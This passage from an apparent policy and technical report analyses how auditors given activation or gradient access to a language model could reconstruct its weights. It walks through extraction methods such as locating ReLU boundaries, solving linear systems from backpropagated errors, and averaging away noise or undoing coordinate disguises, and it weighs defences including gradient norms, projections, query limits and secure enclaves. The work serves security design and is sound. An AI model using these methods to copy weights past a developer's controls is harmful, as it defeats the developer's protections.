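| Copy after brief fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the copy of GPT-2 was much worse than the original, so small errors in the weights evidently add up across the layers. At most six minutes of fine-tuning removed nearly all the difference, so a thief who wants a useful model could tolerate an imperfect recovery. But similar perplexity on one dataset doesn't mean the two models give the same answers on other data, and fine-tuning improves predictions rather than restoring the original weights.

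Conditioning was a serious problem in this attack because repeating one prompt produces almost identical inputs. Li and colleagues therefore ignored every direction whose singular value was less than a ten-millionth of the largest. A higher cut-off threw away useful information, and a lower one let in too much numerical error. Coarser rounding sometimes improved the result because it made the inputs more varied.

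An auditor with ordinary activation access would have an easier task in this respect, because the vectors would arrive in their proper order. The auditor could use varied text and would not have to match entries. But Li and colleagues mostly worked with numbers rounded to 18 binary places, and an interface that returned bf16 values would usually be much less precise.

They also caution that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow. The errors were larger for GPT-2 than for Pythia-70m, and generally for the second feed-forward matrix, which has four times as many inputs as the first. The experiment shows that the algebra works on real trained transformers, but both models are tiny by current standards, so it doesn't establish how accurate a copy of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be.

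### Which activations are enough

Solving Z = WA requires both the input and the output of the same layer, and many audits need less than that. Probes and sparse autoencoders, for example, often use only the running vector after each block. If the company returns nothing else, the auditor sees only what enters and leaves a whole block, which contains attention, normalisation and a feed-forward part. Recovering the weights from these vectors is a nonlinear problem, which Zheng and colleagues solved for synthetic blocks with input vectors they could choose freely. An auditor who submits text gets only the vectors that the earlier blocks produce from it.

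Each additional kind of activation makes the problem easier. If the company also returns the running vector between the attention and feed-forward parts, the auditor can calculate the feed-forward part's output and, except for the learned gains, its normalised input. The output is still a nonlinear function of the input. Zheng and colleagues used 163,840 input-output pairs to recover a ReLU feed-forward part with 1,024 neurons.

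If the company also returns the neurons' outputs, finding each feed-forward matrix becomes a linear problem. The second matrix takes the neurons' outputs as input, and its output is the change in the running vector. For the first matrix, the auditor can solve for each neuron's weights from the positions where that neuron was active, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. For a neuron that is active on a tenth of tokens in a model with a width of 4,096, the auditor would need about 41,000 positions. In a gated block, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so the auditor would need to see at least one of them separately.

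The weights of attention layers are easy to recover if the interface returns the queries, keys and values. Li and colleagues also considered systems that hide these vectors but reveal the attention scores and patterns. The combined value and output weights are then still the solution of a linear system, but it has many more unknowns because each head contributes its own set of inputs. The errors stayed below 0.004 for Pythia-70m but reached almost 0.14 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues could not recover the combined query and key weights, since at a width of 768 the attacker must solve for all 589,824 unknowns in each head together. They left that problem for future work.

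The case that gradients add little to the risk of theft therefore depends on what "activation access" includes. The highest level that Charnock and colleagues propose grants full access to activations. This would include the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, which in exact arithmetic are enough to recover all of their weights. Apollo Research asked for intermediate activations, and a company could meet that request by sharing only the running vectors. An auditor would then have no linear system to solve for the weights of layers inside a block, and gradients could add significantly to the risk.

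## What gradients add to the recovery of weights

Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with activations and gradients could recover a model's internal parameters, its embedding layers "or even weights", and they cite one paper for each. Only one of the three papers used gradients, and those were input gradients, which are hard to exploit in the same way when the input is text. The warning can be supported without those papers, though. The backward pass sends errors through the same matrices as the forward pass, so errors give linear equations for the weights just as activations do. These extra equations are of little use to an auditor who can already read the inputs and outputs of every layer, but they could make recovery possible for one who has only gradients, or gradients and some of the activations.

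### What the cited papers used

For the embedding layers, Charnock and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the output projection matrices of two OpenAI models. The attack used log-probabilities from a public interface, without activations or gradients, so it shows a risk of releasing outputs. Charnock and colleagues would already allow log-probabilities at AL2, their middle level.

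For the weights, they cite the attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on text classifiers. The attackers could run the public BERT model themselves, which gave them something close to activation access, but again they had no gradients. They solved only for the top layer, which has 1,538 parameters in a two-label classifier built on BERT-base. When the developer had also fine-tuned BERT, the attackers first trained a copy to imitate the target and then solved for the top layer on that copy. This raised agreement with the target by up to 4% over imitation alone.

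Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), cited for internal parameters, used gradients in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They considered a company that explains its model's decisions by returning the input gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel or other feature affected the result.

### Recovering a small network from input gradients

If the model is linear, f(x) = w · x, then the gradient of f with respect to x is w at every input, so one gradient query reveals all the weights.

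The main result of Milli and colleagues is for a network with one layer of h ReLU neurons, where h is a number and not the final hidden vector. Neuron i has a vector of input weights A_i and a single output weight w_i:

f(x) = w_1 max(A_1 · x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h · x, 0)

The input gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the neurons that are active at x. It stays constant as x moves, until x crosses a boundary where a neuron switches on or off. Then it jumps by that neuron's w_i A_i. The attack looks for these jumps:

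1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Compare gradients at points on the line, halving the interval each time, until two points very close together have different gradients.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. With high probability only one neuron switched between the two points, so the difference is w_i A_i or −w_i A_i.
4. Continue along the line until all h neurons have turned up.
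5. Query the outputs at 2h points and solve a set of linear equations for the signs.

For example, take two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = 5 max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0) − 2 max(x₁, 0)

At (0.01, 1) both neurons are active and the gradient is (3, 4) + (−2, 0) = (1, 4). At (−0.01, 1) only the first is active and the gradient is (3, 4). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (−2, 0), the second neuron's input weights (1, 0) multiplied by its output weight, −2. The attacker still needs step 5 because the term −2 max(−x₁, 0), which is active on the other side of the boundary, would cause the same jump.

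The number of queries the attack needs grows no faster than h log h, however many inputs the network has. Seeing only outputs multiplies the number of queries by about the number of inputs, which is also how many numbers one gradient contains. Milli and colleagues show that their method also works without access to gradients if the attacker estimates each one by slightly changing one input at a time, so in this setting gradients speed up the theft but aren't required for it.

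Later attacks extended the idea to deeper ReLU networks using outputs alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the attacker finds inputs at which a neuron switches on or off, solves for each neuron's weights up to sign, determines the signs, then removes the recovered layer and repeats the process on the next.

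Milli and colleagues also attacked ordinary image classifiers, for which they had no exact method. They trained a copy to match the target's predictions and, in one version, its input gradients too. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when it got only predictions. When the inputs were random noise, the copy reached 84% accuracy with 10 gradient queries but only 71% with 10,000 prediction queries. Gradients helped less with larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, which classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, they cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold.

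Recovery on MNIST needs fewer gradients than predictions, partly because each gradient contains more numbers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions over ten digits contain 10,000.

The method for exact recovery doesn't carry over to a language model. An attacker can't move continuously along a line between two prompts, because tokens are discrete. An interface that accepted any vector in place of a token would remove this obstacle. The proof also assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more neurons than inputs. A typical feed-forward block has four times as many neurons as inputs.

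In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs. They conclude that a service can hide every parameter and still return gradients almost as useful to an attacker as white-box access. One attack in their review, MEGEX, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without gradients took 20 million. They recommend judging any such signal by comparing the same attacker with and without it. For an auditor, the natural comparison is between gradient access and activation access, which neither Milli and colleagues nor the MEGEX paper covered.

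### The equations in the backward pass

Activations give equations of the form z = Wa. The backward pass gives a second set, which is easiest to see at the output projection matrix U. Under cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the final hidden vector h is:

Uᵀ(p − y)

Katz and colleagues describe this as a weighted sum of token embeddings. If k is the target token and u_k is its row of U, the sum equals Uᵀp − u_k. The term Uᵀp doesn't depend on the target, so it cancels when the auditor runs the same prompt with two different targets and subtracts one sum from the other.

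In the toy model, where the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the derivative is (−0.09, 0.76) when the target is the first token, (0.91, −0.24) when it is the second, and (−0.09, −0.24) when it is the third. The second vector minus the first is (1, −1), which is the first row of U minus the second. The first vector minus the third is (0, 1), which is the third row minus the first. The auditor can therefore compute every difference between rows from three runs of one prompt.

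As with log-probabilities, the auditor still can't detect a vector added to every row of U. Adding such a vector doesn't affect the model's predictions. If the auditor can use one token's logit as the loss, the derivative is that token's complete row, including any added vector.

This is a slow way to find U. For LLaMA 7B, the auditor would need 32,000 targets, one for each token in the vocabulary. Only 4,096 independent pairs of h and logits would be enough, because each list of logits has 32,000 entries while each derivative has 4,096.

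Lower down, suppose the outputs of layer l pass through a nonlinear function s and then enter layer l + 1. The errors at the two layers satisfy:

d_l = s′(z_l) * (W_{l+1}ᵀ d_{l+1})

Here s′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and * multiplies entry by entry. ReLU has slope 1 for active neurons, so each active neuron gives one linear equation for its column of W_{l+1}.

Let the rows of W_{l+1} be (2, −1) and (1, 3), and let both neurons below it be active. An error of (1, 1) at layer l + 1 becomes (3, 2) at layer l, and an error of (1, −1) becomes (1, −4). If the first column is (w₁, w₂), then:

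w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ − w₂ = 1

The solution is (2, 1). The second entries of the errors give the other column, (−1, 3), in the same way. If the second neuron were inactive, its error would be zero both times and the auditor would learn nothing about its column.

An auditor who has only activations gets no new equations from rerunning a prompt, because the activations are the same. If the auditor has the backpropagated errors, each new loss can give new equations for the same prompt. Changing the target is enough, since the differences between the rows of U usually point in as many independent directions as h has entries.

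### When both sets of equations help

For a matrix with n inputs and m outputs, the forward equations determine each row, which has n unknowns, and the backward equations determine each column, which has m. An auditor therefore needs either n independent inputs or m independent errors. In a model of width 4,096, the second feed-forward matrix might have 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs. An auditor would need 16,384 independent inputs to solve for it forwards. If the interface returned the errors on both sides of the matrix, the auditor could solve for it backwards with only 4,096 independent errors.

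Combining the two sets helps less than one might expect. With k independent inputs (and their outputs) and k′ independent errors (and what they become below the layer), the number of weights still undetermined is:

(n − k)(m − k′)

The inputs show how W acts on k directions on one side, and the errors do the same for k′ directions on the other. The part of W that neither covers remains undetermined. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, covering half the directions on each side leaves a quarter of the matrix, about 4.2 million numbers, undetermined. W is fully determined only when one of the two sets covers every direction on its side. So an auditor who has collected enough activations to solve for W gains no new weights from the errors, though the extra equations could reduce the effect of rounding.

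The exception is a direction that the inputs never use. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which the vectors entering a feed-forward block had 64 entries but varied in only 8 directions. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 independent numbers in the first feed-forward matrix without affecting any output. Activations would not reveal those numbers either, but the backward pass would, because the error passed back through the matrix has all 64 entries. Similarly, the derivative at h gives the full differences between rows of U, including their components in the 11 directions missing from GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors. These numbers could matter to a thief who later trained a copy on unfamiliar data.

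### Normalisation, residual connections and smooth functions

In a transformer, weight gradients show the error at each matrix's output. They show the error at its input only if that input comes from another linear layer, either directly or through a nonlinear function. Often another operation lies between the two layers, so the gradients don't show the errors on both sides of every matrix.

A normalisation usually sits between the last block and U. The last feed-forward matrix's gradient then shows the error at the normalisation's input, which differs from the error at h. RMSNorm removes the part of the error along the running vector, because lengthening that vector doesn't change the result. It also multiplies the error by the gains and divides it by the running vector's root mean square. Suppose h = (2, 1) in the toy model came from normalising (4, 2) with equal gains. The row difference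 (1, −1) would then appear as (0.3, −0.6). A second prompt with a different running vector would supply the missing part, but the auditor would also have to work out the two prompts' scales.

Residual connections add the error from inside a block to the error that bypasses it. The auditor can separate the two by subtraction where the gradients of neighbouring matrices reveal the running vector's error on both sides of the block. This problem doesn't arise for the second feed-forward matrix, because its inputs are the neurons' outputs, which no residual connection joins.

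Many models replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, whose slope varies with the pre-activation. The auditor doesn't see the pre-activation, so the slope is an unknown factor in each equation. For a given prompt that factor is the same for every loss, so the auditor can still find each column of the next matrix apart from its scale. An auditor who knows a neuron's exact output can usually work out the slope too. But a negative output has two possible slopes, because GELU dips below zero for moderately negative inputs and rises back towards zero for very negative ones.

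### Weight gradients with no activations at all

Weight gradients alone might be enough to recover much of a transformer. The argument here is a deduction from the chain rule, with no experiment to support it. It assumes that the model has ReLU neurons and biases, and that an auditor submits two-token texts under the standard loss. Only the first token then gets an error, so the auditor can recover each matrix's input exactly by division.

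In a feed-forward block, the gradients of the first matrix W₁ give its input a and the errors d at the neurons. The gradients of the second matrix W₂ give the neurons' outputs r and the error e at the block's output. If neuron j is active, then:

r_j = (row j of W₁) · a + b_j

d_j = (column j of W₂) · e

Both equations are linear, and the auditor knows everything in them except the weights and the bias b_j. In a model of width 4,096, the first has 4,097 unknowns and the second has 4,096. If each neuron is active on a tenth of the texts, about 41,000 texts would be enough to recover both matrices, and the same texts could be used for every block.

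The same approach works for the value and output projections of an attention block. The first token attends only to itself, so its value vector goes straight into the output projection. The auditor can solve for the value weights forwards and the output weights backwards. If several heads share the same values, however, the auditor gets only the sum of those heads' output weights. The auditor cannot recover the query and key weights this way, because their gradients are zero in a two-token text.

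In practice, the auditor's 41,000 texts would all have to begin with different tokens, but LLaMA 7B's vocabulary has fewer tokens than that. Some neurons may activate only on words in context, never on a first token. If a model produces nearly the same internal vectors for every first token, the equations will be badly conditioned and rounding errors will spoil the solution. A start marker before every prompt would also prevent the simple version of the attack.

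### Copying the server's layers in split learning

The closest experiments come from split federated learning, in which many clients and a server train a network together. Each client runs the first layers on its own data and sends the activations and labels to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns its gradient with respect to those activations, which the client uses to update its layers. The server keeps its layers secret and doesn't have to return predictions.

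Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested whether a client could copy the server's layers using these gradients. The attacker knew the design of the hidden layers but not their weights. Li, Rakin and colleagues trained copies because the exact method of Milli and colleagues needs outputs to determine the signs. In one attack, called gradient matching, the client requested gradients for the same image under different labels and trained a copy to match them. Changing the label is like changing the target in a language model.

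The target was an 11-layer VGG-11 network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the copies when the server's weights were almost fixed and the client could make 100,000 gradient queries. The last column is for an attacker who ignored the gradients and trained the missing layers on 1,000 of the original training images.

| Layers on the server | Gradient matching on similar images | Images generated with the help of gradients | Training images, no gradients |
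|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 18.8% | 70.3% |

On two layers, gradient matching produced a copy that gave the same answer as the original on 99.9% of test images, but on eight layers it did barely better than guessing among the ten classes. Gradients added almost nothing for an attacker with some training data. They raised accuracy on eight layers from 70.3% to 71.3% and lowered it slightly on two and five layers.

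The failure on deep stacks is weak evidence that an auditor with weight gradients would also fail. The client sees one error vector, at the bottom of all the hidden layers, and has to infer everything above it. Weight gradients reveal an error at every linear layer, so the auditor can work on one matrix at a time.

Gradient matching also needs the model's weights to stay fixed between queries. When the server trained its layers from scratch, accuracy fell to 53% even with two layers on the server. In 2024, *EMGAN*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, partly solved this problem by training the copy from the start of the server's training instead of at the end. With five layers on the server and no training data, the copy reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for the earlier attack that generated images. An auditor normally studies a finished model, whose weights don't change. All these attacks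 produce a model that behaves like the original, but they don't recover the original's weights.

Researchers have since applied split learning to language models, but their concern is leakage of the client's text rather than the server's weights. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes servers that reconstruct a client's text from its activations, or send back forged gradients to make the client's layers reveal more. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) compares an attacker who sees only the activations at the split with one who also sees the returned gradients. Repeating this comparison with the server's weights as the target would directly measure what gradients add to weight recovery.

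### Equations per query

The table compares four kinds of access for a matrix with n inputs and m outputs. A query is one prompt of T tokens with one loss. The rows for activations and activation gradients apply when the interface returns the vectors on both sides of the matrix at every token. The row for weight gradients applies to the feed-forward matrices of a ReLU model with biases, and depends on the untested deduction above.

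| What the interface returns | Equations per query | Queries needed per layer | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (logits) | One per vocabulary token at each prediction, but h is unknown too | For U, slightly more than n predictions; no general method for deeper layers from text alone | For U, an n by n matrix, or a rotation if the attacker can exploit normalisation |
| Activations | T for each row | About n / T | Directions that no input uses |
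| Weight gradients, two-token texts | One for each active neuron's weights in each matrix | The model's width divided by the share of texts on which a neuron is active | Weights of neurons that are never active; the second matrix's bias |
| Activation gradients | About T for each column | About m / T | Directions that no error uses; for U, one vector added to every row |

The rotation in the first row comes from the final normalisation, which places the hidden vectors on a sphere. Multiplying by U stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who fits that ellipsoid to the logits can find U up to a rotation. Khilar did this almost perfectly at a width of 64, where the fit has 2,080 unknowns, but at a width of 4,096 it would have 8.4 million.

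Weight gradients yield far fewer clean pairs per query than activations. An auditor with activations gets 4,096 input-output pairs at every layer from a 4,096-token prompt. An auditor with weight gradients gets one input and one error at each matrix from a two-token text. Longer texts put more information into the gradient, but in mixed form. To collect 16,384 pairs, the first auditor could send four long prompts, while the second would have to send 16,384 short texts. The model would process only about twice as many tokens for the second auditor, so the amount of computation need not be prohibitive, but thousands of two-token requests look much less like ordinary audit work.

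Access to activations removes most of this disadvantage, because an auditor who knows the layer's inputs can use regression to split one long prompt's gradient into thousands of backpropagated errors. But if the interface also returns the layer's outputs, the auditor doesn't need the errors.

Gradients add most when a company shares only the running vectors, because recovering a feed-forward part from those alone is a nonlinear problem. The gradient of the second matrix, W₂, gives the neurons' outputs, and the running vectors before and after the feed-forward part give the matrix's output. Finding W₂ is then a linear problem, whatever the nonlinear function, and would take about 16,384 two-token texts for a block with 16,384 neurons. If the model has no biases, each text leaves one scale factor unknown, but each also gives 4,096 equations, so a few extra texts should be enough to determine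 the scale factors too.

The same approach should work for the gated blocks of recent models. Once the auditor has W₂, the errors at the two side-by-side layers show how much each layer contributed to a neuron's output, and recovering each layer's weights also becomes a linear problem.

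## Whether an interface can give auditors gradients without giving them the weights

To address the risk of reverse engineering, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer run the model behind an application programming interface (API), so that the parameters never leave its servers, or bring the evaluators on site. They take both ideas from Casper and colleagues. Such an API stops an auditor from copying the weights, but the auditor can still calculate them if the API returns enough of a linear layer's inputs and outputs, or of the backpropagated errors on both sides of the layer.

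Casper and colleagues wrote that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent reconstruction. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little. But if the API returned each weight multiplied by the activation it acts on, the auditor could divide by the activation to get the weight. They said that designing an API that is both secure and flexible enough for auditing is an open area of research.

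A company could return less than the raw vectors. Most of the estimates below of what an auditor could still learn come from the algebra rather than from experiments.

### Returning only the size of the gradient

The simplest option is to return one number per layer, such as the gradient norm ‖G‖, which is the square root of the sum of G's squared entries. For a single token, every entry of G is one entry of d multiplied by one entry of a, so the squares factor:

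‖G‖² = (a · a)(d · d)

With a = (2, −1, 3) and d = (0.5, −0.25), the two factors are 14 and 0.3125. Their product, 4.375, is the sum of the six squared entries of G. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, used this identity to find the gradient norm for every example in a batch without computing each gradient separately. The extra work grows with the width of a layer instead of the square of its width.

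Goodfellow's version covers one input vector per example. For a prompt of several tokens, entry (i, j) of G is the sum over tokens t of d_t,i a_t,j. Squaring it gives a sum over all pairs of tokens s and t:

G_ij² = Σ_s Σ_t d_s,i d_t,i a_s,j a_t,j

Adding up over all i turns the errors into the inner product d_s · d_t, and adding up over all j does the same for the inputs:

‖G‖² = Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(d_s · d_t)

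For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) with errors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the terms for each token with itself are 5 and 10. The cross terms are zero because the errors are at right angles. The total is 15, which matches the sum of the squared entries of G, 1 + 4 + 9 + 1.

An auditor can learn most from these norms at the output projection matrix U, where the errors p − y are known. The norm for a single prediction gives the length of h. If the auditor also gets the norm for the summed loss on two predictions, subtracting the two individual squared norms from its square leaves the cross term, which gives the inner product of the two hidden vectors. With enough of these inner products, the auditor can reconstruct a set of hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the same lengths and inner product as (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), which are the same vectors turned by 90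 degrees.

If the API also returned logits, the auditor would then know U up to a rotation, which would take about 8.4 million norms at a width of 4,096. Khilar's ellipsoid method also recovers U up to a rotation, using logits alone and with about the same number of unknowns, so the norms add little to the risk of exposing U. In deeper layers, the auditor knows neither factor. Determining a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take at least 16.8 million norms, one for each weight, and the equations would be nonlinear.

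The norms are also of limited use for auditing, because they can show which prompts produce a strong training signal and in which layers, but not what the signal represents. A company could return more useful numbers, such as a probe's score on an activation or the estimated effect of a patch, but letting the auditor choose them freely would be risky. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so 4,096 independent probes applied to the same text would reveal all 4,096 entries. The company would have to limit the number of probes for each vector.

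### Random projections

Random projection compresses a gradient into k numbers. Each number is a sum of all the gradient's entries, with every entry first multiplied by a fixed random value. With suitable scaling, the inner product of two compressed gradients is close to that of the originals. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.03 when k is 1,000.

Compressing a gradient heavily does not necessarily hide it. A one-token gradient with 67 million entries contains only 20,479 independent numbers. If the interface compresses it a thousandfold, to 65,536 numbers, an auditor who knows the random lists still has about three equations for each unknown and could probably reconstruct all of G.

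Releasing a random 1% of the entries is no safer. In a one-token gradient, any two rows are multiples of each other, so a few entries determine the rest. If the first row is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the second begins with −0.5, the second row must be (−0.5, 0.25, −0.75). In the larger matrix, a random 1% would reveal about 41 entries in each row, which is easily enough to link all the rows.

Summing over tokens helps the company. A gradient for 100 tokens with independent inputs and errors has about two million independent numbers, so neither 65,536 sums nor 1% of the entries would determine the gradient. But an auditor can submit a two-token text, so k must be safe for a single token. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, k must be well below 8,191.

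The company must also use the same random lists every time. If it drew new ones for each query, an auditor who knew them could resubmit one prompt and collect another k equations about the same gradient. With fixed lists, repeating the prompt gives no new equations. Changing the target does, but it also produces a new error vector, so at k = 1,000 each new target adds 1,000 equations and up to 4,096 unknowns.

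Compressing gradients approximately preserves their averages and the angles between them, so an auditor can still find prompts that affect the model in similar ways, or train a detector on the compressed vectors. The same applies to compressed activations. Tools that need individual entries, such as the logit lens and attribution patching for single neurons, no longer work.

### Noise and rounding

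Noise interferes with theft more than with detection, because detecting a concept requires measuring the activation along only one direction, while stealing the weights requires measuring it along all of them. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries and length 1, so a typical entry is about 0.016. If the company adds independent noise of that size to every entry, the noise is about as long as the activation, but along any one direction it is still only about 0.016. A concept that moves the activation by 0.1 along a known direction would stand out clearly even in a single reading.

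For weight recovery, suppose the company adds this noise to a layer's outputs but returns exact inputs, and the inputs spread evenly over all 4,096 directions. The relative error in the weights after N token positions is then roughly:

√(4,096 / N)

At 8,192 positions the error is about 70%. Reducing it to 1% takes 41 million positions, ten thousand times the minimum needed without noise. Real inputs are much less evenly spread, so they would require more positions. But 41 million positions are only 10,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens, and an auditor might ask for that many activations to train a sparse autoencoder.

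Noise on the inputs is different, because more data doesn't remove its effect. Suppose z = 2a, where a has a variance of 1, and the company adds noise with a variance of 0.25 to a. As the auditor collects more examples, the regression slope will approach 2/1.25 = 1.6 instead of 2. An auditor who knows the noise variance can correct the slope by multiplying it by 1.25. If the company doesn't disclose the variance, the auditor can estimate it by requesting the same vector twice and comparing the results.

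The auditor can also average the noise away by repeating requests. Averaging a hundred readings of one vector cuts the noise tenfold. To prevent this, the company would have to make the noise at each token depend only on the text up to that token. Adding the same noise whenever a prompt is repeated wouldn't be enough, because in a causal language model, changing the last word leaves all the earlier activations unchanged. An auditor could therefore get fresh noise on them by trying different endings.

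Rounding doesn't change between requests, but even very coarse rounding leaves a lot of information. If the company returned exact inputs but only the sign of each output, each sign would show which side of a boundary the input lay on. With enough inputs, the auditor could locate the boundary and so find the direction of the corresponding row of W, though not its length.

### Limits on the number of queries

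A limit on queries has to count vectors rather than prompts, because with raw activations, four long prompts could be enough to recover every linear layer.

If the company returned inputs and outputs at only 1,000 positions, 12.7 million of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer would remain undetermined. An auditor could still train many simple probes on those 1,000 positions, but not a sparse autoencoder. The protection may be weaker than this figure suggests, because activations often vary much more in some directions than in others. A thief who knew how W acts on the 1,000 directions with the most variation might have a fair approximation of the layer.

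Limits work better for weight gradients. Recovering the feed-forward matrices from two-token gradients would take about 41,000 texts, while many gradient-based audits need far fewer. Katz and colleagues, for example, used 100 prompts. A limit of a few thousand gradients could therefore allow useful audits while staying well below the number needed to steal the matrices. However, if the API also returns activations, one long prompt can yield thousands of separate backpropagated errors, so the company would have to count those toward the limit too.

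Limiting how fast an auditor can send queries protects the weights less than limiting the total number of queries. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At about 2,000 texts a day, an auditor could submit 41,000 in that time. Any limit also has to cover auditors who pool their results, and successive versions of a model that share most of their weights.

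### Disguising the coordinates

A company could also return complete vectors in disguised coordinates, instead of reducing the information. The best-developed method comes from decentralised training, in which many people who don't trust one another train a model together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which is meant to stop any participant from collecting the whole model. Each participant holds only a few layers at a time, but an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new identities until they had seen every layer.

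Their system regularly inserts a random invertible matrix T and its inverse between neighbouring parts of the model. One part absorbs T into its weights and the next absorbs the inverse. The two cancel, so the model's behaviour stays the same, but parts collected at different times no longer fit together.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. They calculated that making a change every 30 seconds would slow Llama-3.2-1B by about 3%. They also simulated a thief who combined layers of that model taken at different times. The combined model initially performed no better than an untrained one, and repairing it by fine-tuning took about 60% or more of the compute needed to train from scratch.

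This protection would not extend to an auditor who receives activations. If T stays the same, the auditor can solve for the weights in the disguised coordinates, and the resulting copy works as well as the original because the disguises cancel inside it too. If T changes, an auditor who sees the activations for the same inputs before and after the change can solve for the matrix that connects them, an attack that Long and colleagues describe.

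Suppose the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) come back as (−2, 1) and (−1, 3) after a change of coordinates. These two pairs are enough to show that the change rotated the vectors by 90 degrees, so a new vector that arrives as (−1, 2) must have been (2, 1) in the old coordinates. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical against their system because it needs identical inputs before and after the change, which is easy to prevent. But an auditor chooses the inputs, and could resubmit the same calibration text after every change.

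The company could change T for every prompt. The auditor would then have to start each prompt with the calibration text, which would need to produce 4,096 independent vectors at a width of 4,096. A prompt length limit too short for that many vectors would prevent a full solution. Together, the two measures would also prevent most audits, because a probe trained on one prompt's activations would be useless on the next.

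While T stays fixed, many audit methods work normally. An auditor can train probes on the disguised vectors, and if T is a rotation, all lengths and angles are unchanged. Attribution patching works even when T isn't a rotation, because multiplying the activations by T multiplies their derivatives by the inverse transpose of T, and the two cancel in the inner product. Existing SAEs and the logit lens wouldn't work, because they need the original coordinates.

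Long and colleagues warn that their own system prevents safety evaluations, including checks for unwanted correlations in the activations, and that it could help people host harmful models without fear of a takedown.

### Running the audit beside the model

A company can avoid sending out vectors by running the auditor's code on its own servers and releasing only the results. The code can read every activation and gradient while it runs. It can also change activations and compute second derivatives, which an API returning only gradients would not allow.

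Casper and colleagues describe a version called a flexible query API. The company gives auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their tests on these, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. The alternative is to give auditors full access in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. An auditor in such a room could solve for the weights, so the room's security has to prevent them from taking the weights out.

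Whoever reviews the results has the same task. Malicious code could hide weights in the last digits of an ordinary-looking table, and a reviewer might not notice. A limit on file size helps even if the reviewer misses them. At 4 bits per weight, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 8.4 megabytes, so a 100-kilobyte report could hold little more than 1% of it. The raw inputs and outputs that determine the same matrix take up 67 megabytes in bf16.

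The auditor mainly loses flexibility. An auditor who notices something odd in a set of activations has to write another test and wait for approval before looking more closely. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the right test on the right model.

Secure enclaves can solve the problem of trust. They are protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't read, and they can prove cryptographically which software is running. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a platform from Tinfoil, the company that published the account. The model and the auditor's test run inside the enclave, and controls on outgoing data restrict what the auditor receives. The proposed system would let auditors capture and steer activations, see how the model routes tokens between its specialised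 parts, and compute input gradients, but weight gradients are not among the listed features.

The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. With the tools for reading activations attached, the enclave's protection made the model about 33% slower, compared with about 7% in normal operation. McCann-Sayles and Verma trace nearly all of the difference to the tools' design, which makes the main processor send each instruction to the graphics chips separately. The enclave has to encrypt that traffic. They expect that better software could remove some of the delay.

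As the vendor, Tinfoil has an interest in presenting the trial as a success, but others have tested parts of the approach. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. Google DeepMind (2026) described evaluations inside an enclave that keep the test questions secret from the model's owner. Both pilots are evidence that a company and an evaluator can run a test without showing each other their secrets, but not evidence about how to release gradients safely.

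*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for reading a model's internals inside an enclave, with a controlled route for results. It similarly concludes that the hardware is ready, but developers still have to build and test the interface. Until they do, it's unclear how much useful detail a reviewer could release without releasing enough to reconstruct the weights.

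### What companies, evaluators and regulators have done

Recent proposals discuss deeper access at length but give little attention to gradients as a separate form of it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) came from a Google-supported project and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It includes both gradients and weights in its highest access level, so an auditor at that level would not need to calculate the weights from the gradients. Its more detailed list of model internals includes activations, weights and architecture but not gradients.

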